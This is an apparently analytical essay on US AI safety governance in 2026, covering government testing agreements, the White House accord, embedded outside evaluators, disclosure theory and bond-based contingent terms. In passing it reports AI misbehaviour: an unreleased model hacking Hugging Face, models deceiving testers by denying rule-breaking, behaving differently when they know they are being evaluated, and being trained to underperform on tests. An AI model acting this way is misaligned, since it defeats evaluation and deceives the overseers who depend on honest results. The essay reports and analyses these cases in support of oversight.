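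Later that month OpenAI staggered the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman wrote on 26 June that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The request resembled the order's provision on trusted partners, but the agencies had not yet designed the framework, and approving access customer by customer went further than helping to choose partners.

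OpenAI may have complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It may also have shared the officials' worries about hacking, or wanted their goodwill in the coming talks. Altman's remark suggests reluctance, which fits the first and third reasons better than the second.

### A framework behind closed doors

By early July the government was negotiating release standards with developers. Stan (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. An announcement seemed possible within a week.

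On 4 August, the White House met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others to discuss the safety framework, with no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework around then but kept it private, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

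They had reason to be. A company that can't read the terms can't estimate what they would cost it, while its larger rivals helped write them. Some details probably have to stay secret, because a published hacking benchmark could help attackers. But that wouldn't explain hiding the deadlines or what happens after a worrying result, which outsiders need to know to judge whether a developer has complied.

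### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump had ordered agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

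The text fits on one page. Each company promises four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and stop them from hacking into systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee all this and receive the reports

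Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories committed to its steps "regardless of whether this is required" and accepted that it might make sense to turn them into law as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it, and does not specify what an auditor must test.

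Trump then created a task force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day clock, and asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

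On 3 December the task force and the six companies set deadlines for the promises. By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for those controls, and would "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, as CNA reported. The schedule sets no date for finishing an audit (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A company could therefore meet the December audit requirement by hiring an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

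### The terms side by side

| | Testing agreements (May) | Executive order (June) | Accord and its dates (September and December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Federal agencies | The company's own team and an auditor it hires |
| When | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Monitoring during training and use; no date for completing an audit |
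| Access | Often models with reduced or no safeguards | Covered models, with protection for trade secrets | The accord leaves this to the company and its auditor |
| If a test goes badly | CAISI's announcement mentions no consequence | The order sets none | The company fixes the problem and its board committee checks |
| Who can enforce | CAISI's announcement mentions nobody | Nobody; the order creates no enforceable rights | No agency has the job |

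The government learns most from the testing agreements. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. The board might still act on them, and directors would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't been warned.

A failed test does not stop a release under any of the three texts. The Commerce Department could still try to stop one with export controls, as it did with Fable 5, and that possibility probably gives a bad CAISI result more weight than the texts do. American consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could also investigate a company that broke a public promise, for example by advertising an independent audit and never commissioning one. Ferguson's place on the task force could make the threat of an investigation more believable, or make him less willing to embarrass the White House.

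### Why the companies signed the accord

No federal law seemed close in September. Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety rules, and Congress had gone home without passing any. When *p* is small, the theory predicts promises that demand little of developers, and the accord's promises fit that prediction. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that many developers already had internal safety teams. Developers whose most powerful models fall under Illinois law will also need an outside audit from 2028.

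But a company that wanted these controls anyway would also have signed, and some executives had been calling for similar measures for weeks. Their companies' models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, and customers presumably wanted reassurance. The signatures alone cannot show which motive mattered more.

Meta signed the accord but refused to sign the European code, which also requires outside evaluation by default. Its main objection to the code was therefore probably not that outsiders would examine its models. Meta may have signed the accord because the request came from the White House instead of Brussels, or because the accord lets it decide what the auditor sees. Its contract with the auditor, if Meta publishes it, would help distinguish between these explanations.

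The threat may have grown before the December meeting. On 9 October the task force said developers must report security incidents, and in November California sued OpenAI. Dates for the accord would be a natural response from companies that now feared stricter rules, and also a natural next step for a new task force with its own deadline.

### Washington and Britain's testers

Governments can also use voluntary requests to reduce testing. The Trump administration had asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It had reversed that decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

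The report gives no reason for the original request. Officials may have worried about leaks, or wanted the US government to learn of dangerous abilities before any other government did. A developer that complied gave up a second set of expert testers, who might have found something CAISI missed. It would also have had less independent evidence to show if the US government later called its model unsafe.

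The request had no more legal force than a request to limit a launch, but a company that depended on the Commerce Department's goodwill would have hesitated to refuse. Such requests let officials influence foreign testing without having to defend a rule in court or in public.

### How companies kept their promises of 2023

President Biden had tried voluntary commitments first. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined later. Their eight promises included letting inside and outside experts attack their models to find weaknesses. The promises were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

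In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies. They broke the eight promises into detailed criteria and awarded points for what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

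A zero here means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. It may still have had good security, since companies have a reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Other promises, such as publishing reports on what a model can do, require disclosure, so a company that discloses nothing has failed to keep them. The scores also don't measure how much the companies did because of the commitments, and OpenAI might still have scored 83% if it had never signed.

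After Trump won the 2024 election, the news site FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* also describes a review by MIT Technology Review, which found more progress on attacking models to find flaws and on cybersecurity than on public reporting and ways for outsiders to report problems. Companies may have put more effort into work they needed to do anyway. Their record since then is hard to interpret because state laws and the European code began to cover some of the same practices in 2025 and 2026.

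### Fast and informative, or a substitute for law?

Voluntary terms can take effect quickly. Agencies had about two months to produce the early-access framework, and the accord's signatories had three months to hire auditors. The Illinois law gives developers until 2028. An agreement is also easier to change than a statute when a new kind of model appears, and NIST says the drafters of the testing agreements allowed for this.

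Voluntary tests and audits can also give a government information it needs before it writes a law. CAISI's tests show officials what unreleased models can do. The first audits under the accord could show what an audit costs and whether two competent auditors reach the same verdict. Legislators in California and Illinois had to guess both. But if the reports stay with the companies' boards and nobody shares the results, only the developers will learn the true costs.

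The case against voluntary terms is that they bind nobody and reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate. As in the model by Maxwell and his co-authors, companies might do just enough to persuade campaigners and legislators that a law isn't worth the trouble. Opponents of regulation can cite Trump's talk of self-policing and the accord's vague wording about later legislation. The 2023 commitments were also supposed to lead to regulation, but three years later Congress had not passed the necessary legislation.

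So far the accord has not stopped lawmakers from acting. In October, California enacted laws on validating AI auditors. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act contains many of the accord's principles, including independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. The accord could help the bill, because a company that has already hired an auditor has less to lose from a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

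Those rivals matter because the accord covers only six companies. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, nor did any small developer. If one of them skipped the audits and released a dangerous model, the signatories would also face the public's anger and perhaps a stricter law. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they can't force anyone else to adopt them, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. A statute could apply the standards to everyone and would give the companies a better defence against such suits.

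## Outside evaluators, mediators and contingent terms

An auditor hired under the White House accord reports to the company's own board, so the government may learn little from the audit. If a developer wants officials to believe its claims, it can show them evidence or let an independent evaluator examine its models and publish the results. A mediator can hear both sides in confidence. If they still disagree about the risk, they can agree on terms that depend on what happens later.

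### When silence counts as bad news

Verifiable disclosure means revealing evidence that the other side or a third party can check, such as the full records of a safety test. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a party may disclose such evidence even when nobody can force it to.

Suppose a developer has tested a new model, and officials will order a pause that matches the danger: one week for a safe model, six for a middling one and eight for a dangerous one. They think the three types are equally likely. If every developer kept quiet, officials would order the average, five weeks. The developer of a safe model would therefore show its results to get one week. Officials then know that a silent developer has a middling or dangerous model, so they order seven weeks. The developer of a middling model now shows its results too, to get six. The developer of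 a dangerous model gets eight weeks whether it speaks or not.

The argument assumes that the developer has the evidence, that officials know it does, and that showing it costs nothing. The result changes when these assumptions fail:

| Situation | Who shows its results | Pause for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free | Safe and middling types | 8 weeks |
| Disclosure costs as much as a three-week pause | Safe type only | 7 weeks |
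| Disclosure costs as much as a seven-week pause | Nobody | 5 weeks |
| Disclosure is free, but half of all developers have no results | Safe types that have results | 5.8 weeks |

Disclosure might do harm because the test records contain trade secrets or would teach attackers how to misuse the model. In the last row, officials can't tell a developer that is hiding bad results from one that has no results. The middling type therefore withholds its results, because it then pauses for 5.8 weeks instead of six, and the dangerous type gains even more by doing the same. A developer with a safe model and no results pauses for almost five weeks longer than it should.

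Developers can also choose not to test for a risk. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) analyses a party that privately decides both which tests to run and which results to reveal. Officials could respond by requiring a particular test or making developers register each test before running it.

People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), participants with bad news often withheld it, and those who were told nothing did not lower their estimates enough in response.

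Developers have less reason to reveal their costs than to reveal good test results. In the earlier audit menu, the low-cost developer would have lost its gain of 16 if it had proved its costs. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties who, like this developer, do not want the other side to know everything about them. It finds that, in some equilibria, such a party is worse off being able to prove something than having no proof.

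A party might be more willing to reveal its costs if it could control how the other side used the information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), by DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, studies agents that can commit to reveal what they know only to a counterpart that has made a suitable commitment. For instance, a developer could promise to open its accounts only if the agency had already committed to reveal how much it valued the audit and to pay the midpoint between that value and the developer's cost. Neither side could then use the other's figure to demand a better price.

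DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such commitments can make an efficient outcome possible without a mediator. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because parties that can prove their figures need no incentive to report them honestly. But the agents in the model are computer programs that can inspect each other. A company and an agency would need a substitute for that inspection, perhaps the kind of mutually trusted server that DiGiovanni suggests for AI agents. A developer's accounts might show what an audit would cost it, but it is hard to think of a document that would prove what the audit is worth to a government.

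### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can reduce what a company loses through disclosure by examining the company's secrets and publishing only its own conclusions. In the example above, if an evaluator cut that loss from three weeks to half a week, the developer of the middling model would disclose too.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same access to AI companies' systems as employees have. Mint reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to provide this access. Evaluators wanted it because they had usually tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

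The companies and the evaluators then had to negotiate the details. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

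By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position. The evaluators had little leverage beyond refusing the work, but more than 200 researchers had signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for it. Amodei's public promise may also have helped them, because a refusal by respected evaluators would have embarrassed Anthropic.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

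OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce will stay for six weeks. Their terms are tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, with selected evaluations and records |
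| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in depth to others | Approved researchers |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
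| What the evaluator can reveal about its limits | It can publicly dispute a redaction | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | It can report which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

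In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Illinois auditors will do that from 2028. He also quoted three safety researchers, recently fired by OpenAI, who saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may hold a grudge, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, saw evaluators bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access in his last week at the company.

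How well an evaluator can work depends on whether it can tell what is missing. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI and ended up spending six. A fuller set of transcripts arrived only on their third visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

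### Who pays, and who hears the findings

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much it matters that companies choose and pay their own auditors. They studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often falsely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

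AI evaluators have different financial arrangements with developers. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is also working unpaid at OpenAI, which covers Transluce's computing costs. Anthropic will pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, although the evaluators argued in their open letter against other significant commercial ties of this kind.

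An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because it needs the company to grant it access again. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but they admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. METR has still published unwelcome conclusions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

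Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Unlike those inspectors, METR doesn't work for the government. Transluce's full report will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and the terms Transluce has published mention no right to take findings to officials. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and an unreleased model carried out the Hugging Face attack.

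The government could still get such findings indirectly. California's attorney general has a right to meet the foundation's directors twice a year and could ask about the report. A more direct and reliable way would be for the contract to let the evaluator answer an agency's specific questions, such as whether a model still in training has a dangerous ability, without handing over the underlying records. Developers might resist, since an honest answer could lead to an order like the one against Claude Fable 5. A company that expects its evaluators to report to the government also has more reason to limit what the evaluators see.

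Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors ask for time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. The delay protects users if the finding would help attackers, but a government negotiating over a release that week would want to know at once.

### Testing by a rival

A competitor has the skill to find faults in a model and a commercial reason to search thoroughly. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Mint reported that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, and that OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

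The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September that the two companies and their lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement to do this again early in 2026. Each would have tested the other's commercial models through the ordinary developer API and kept none of the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the deal excluded unreleased models.

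It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic ever signed the agreement. Mint described the talks as continuing, but SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* places them earlier in the year. It reports that a person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had finished the deal before OpenAI's hacking incidents. Both companies declined to comment.

Excluding unreleased models would have left out the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. Rivals might also exaggerate each other's faults, or understate them in the hope of getting the same treatment. A government could learn more from the exchange if both companies had to give it their results before seeing each other's.

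Antitrust law may also discourage such cooperation. One of the suits over an alleged slowdown relies on the companies' own public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Testing for faults is different, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has said the company needs no antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. But two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain dangers, including loss of control over AI systems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

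### A mediator who keeps confidences

A mediator can help by keeping some of what it learns private, unlike an evaluator, which publishes its findings. In the imaginary case at the beginning, the company would accept an audit of up to three weeks and the agency would accept one as short as two, but neither would admit it. A mediator who heard both limits in private could propose two and a half weeks. If the limits did not overlap, the mediator could report that no deal was possible without revealing either limit.

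The two sides might still exaggerate to the mediator, who is in the same position as the coordinator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof. The theorem therefore applies to mediated talks too.

*Mediation and Peace* (Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who can only make recommendations and cannot stop either side from fighting. Suppose a developer and a government dispute terms worth 100, and each has either a strong or a weak legal case. Going to court wastes 30. Two equally matched sides then get 35 each, while a strong side gets 55 and a weak opponent gets 15.

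If a strong side thinks its opponent is as likely to be weak as strong, it expects 45 from court and will accept an even split of 50. If it learns that its opponent is weak, it will refuse anything below 55. A weak side that expects this will hide its weakness or bluff, and the dispute can end in court. A mediator who recommends 50 without telling either side what the other said can keep both willing to settle.

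In this easy case, the two sides could agree on an even split without a mediator and without disclosing whether they are strong or weak. When weak cases are more common, a strong side will expect more than 50 from court and reject the even split. The mediator then has to base the recommendation on what each side has confided, but sometimes give the same recommendation in different cases so that a strong side rarely learns for certain that its opponent is weak. Hörner and colleagues prove that in their model a mediator who does this well can prevent as much conflict as an arbitrator with the power to impose a settlement. Simple forms of direct talk between the two sides prevent less conflict because they offer no confidentiality.

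The result depends on both sides trusting the mediator to keep secrets and follow the announced method. That could be difficult when one side is a government, since public-records laws or a legislative inquiry might force officials to reveal what the mediator told them. The independent experts who drafted the European code resembled mediators fairly closely, but they wrote the terms themselves instead of carrying private offers between the parties.

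### Negotiated rules in the United States

US federal agencies have decades of experience with a related procedure called negotiated rule-making, which Congress endorsed in a 1990 law. An agency brings together the companies, campaigners and other groups that a regulation would affect, usually with a neutral facilitator. If they agree on a text, the agency proposes it as the rule, and the public can comment as usual. Supporters hoped this would save time and prevent lawsuits.

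In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Cary Coglianese found little sign that negotiating rules saved time or reduced lawsuits. The Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules took a little under three years on average, compared with about three years for similar rules. Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules (50%) in court, compared with about 26% of the agency's significant rules overall. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped devise the procedure, disputed how Coglianese measured the time and argued that many of the lawsuits were minor and soon settled. The agency also chose which rules to negotiate. If it picked the most contentious ones, they might have attracted even more lawsuits without the talks.

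Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein (2000) drew on interviews with about 150 participants in eight negotiated and six conventional rule-makings at the same agency. Participants in the negotiated ones were more satisfied with both the process and the final rule, and they thought they had learned more. However, a committee can be satisfied with an inefficient rule if the costs fall on people who took no part in the negotiation.

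For AI safety terms, what participants learn may matter more than the time they save. A committee of developers, security experts and officials could find out which parts of an audit are expensive before they become law. But three years is too long to settle a dispute about a model that is already on sale. It is also hard to infer much from 12 rules about how often talks on a new subject would succeed.

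### Terms that depend on later events

Two parties can also reach a deal without resolving their disagreement about the danger. Suppose a developer wants to launch a model now, while officials want a three-month pause that would remove a serious fault. Launching now is worth $10 million more to the developer than waiting. An incident would cause $100 million in damage. The developer honestly puts the chance of an incident at 2%, and officials put it at 20%.

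The developer expects damage of 2 and sees no reason to wait. Officials expect damage of 20 and won't allow the launch. Now suppose the developer offers a bond of 110, which it loses if an incident happens:

| (Millions of dollars) | Developer, at 2% | Officials, at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of launching now, without a bond | Gains 10 | Expect damage of 20 |
| Expected payment from a bond of 110 | 2.2 | 22 |
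| Expected payment from a bond of 40 | 0.8 | 8 |

With the bond of 110, the developer expects to come out 7.8 ahead and officials expect the payment to more than cover the damage, so both accept. The bond also helps reveal what the developer believes, because if it privately thought the chance of an incident was above about 9%, it would expect to lose more than 10 on the bond and would refuse.

But the two sides cannot both be right. If the chance really is 20%, the launch produces a benefit of 10 and average damage of 20, and the bond only determines who bears the loss. It would compensate the victims only if the government passed the money on to them, and money could not make up for some kinds of harm.

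**Limited liability** can stop the bond from separating careful developers from careless ones. If the developer can pay no more than 40, officials expect to collect only 8 and reject the deal. A developer that privately puts the chance of an incident at 20% would now sign, because it gains 10 and expects to lose only 8. Putting the full sum in escrow beforehand or buying insurance would help, but a start-up might not be able to afford either.

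This problem has occurred in American coal mining. Since 1977 federal law has required mining companies to guarantee the cost of restoring the land, often with a bond. Some states let large companies promise to pay out of their own funds instead, and in 2015 and 2016 several of the largest, including Peabody Energy, went bankrupt with such promises outstanding.

**A contingent term can fail if one side can manipulate its trigger.** If the developer could hide half of all incidents, officials would expect to collect only 11 from the bond of 110, and they would refuse it. The developer would also have a reason to monitor its models less closely. If officials had the final say on what counts as an incident, they could count a trivial fault. A developer that saw a 10% chance of this would expect to lose another 11 and would not sign.

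A pause triggered by a test result has similar weaknesses. Suppose a developer would lose 100 from a pause that begins only if a test shows that its model can carry out a serious attack. A developer that puts the chance of that result at 5% expects to lose 5 and may well accept, while officials who put it at 60% think a pause is more likely than not. But if the officials are right, a developer that could cut the chance to 10%, by submitting a weaker version or training the model to do badly on the test, would save 50 on average.

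The model might also distort the result without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. An evaluator with access to training records would be more likely to notice either kind of distortion than one who sees only the final score. The parties could also let that evaluator decide whether the trigger has been met, perhaps using a shared measure such as Anthropic's proposed severity scale. They would need to agree beforehand on who chooses the evaluator, who pays it and whether it can report directly to the government.
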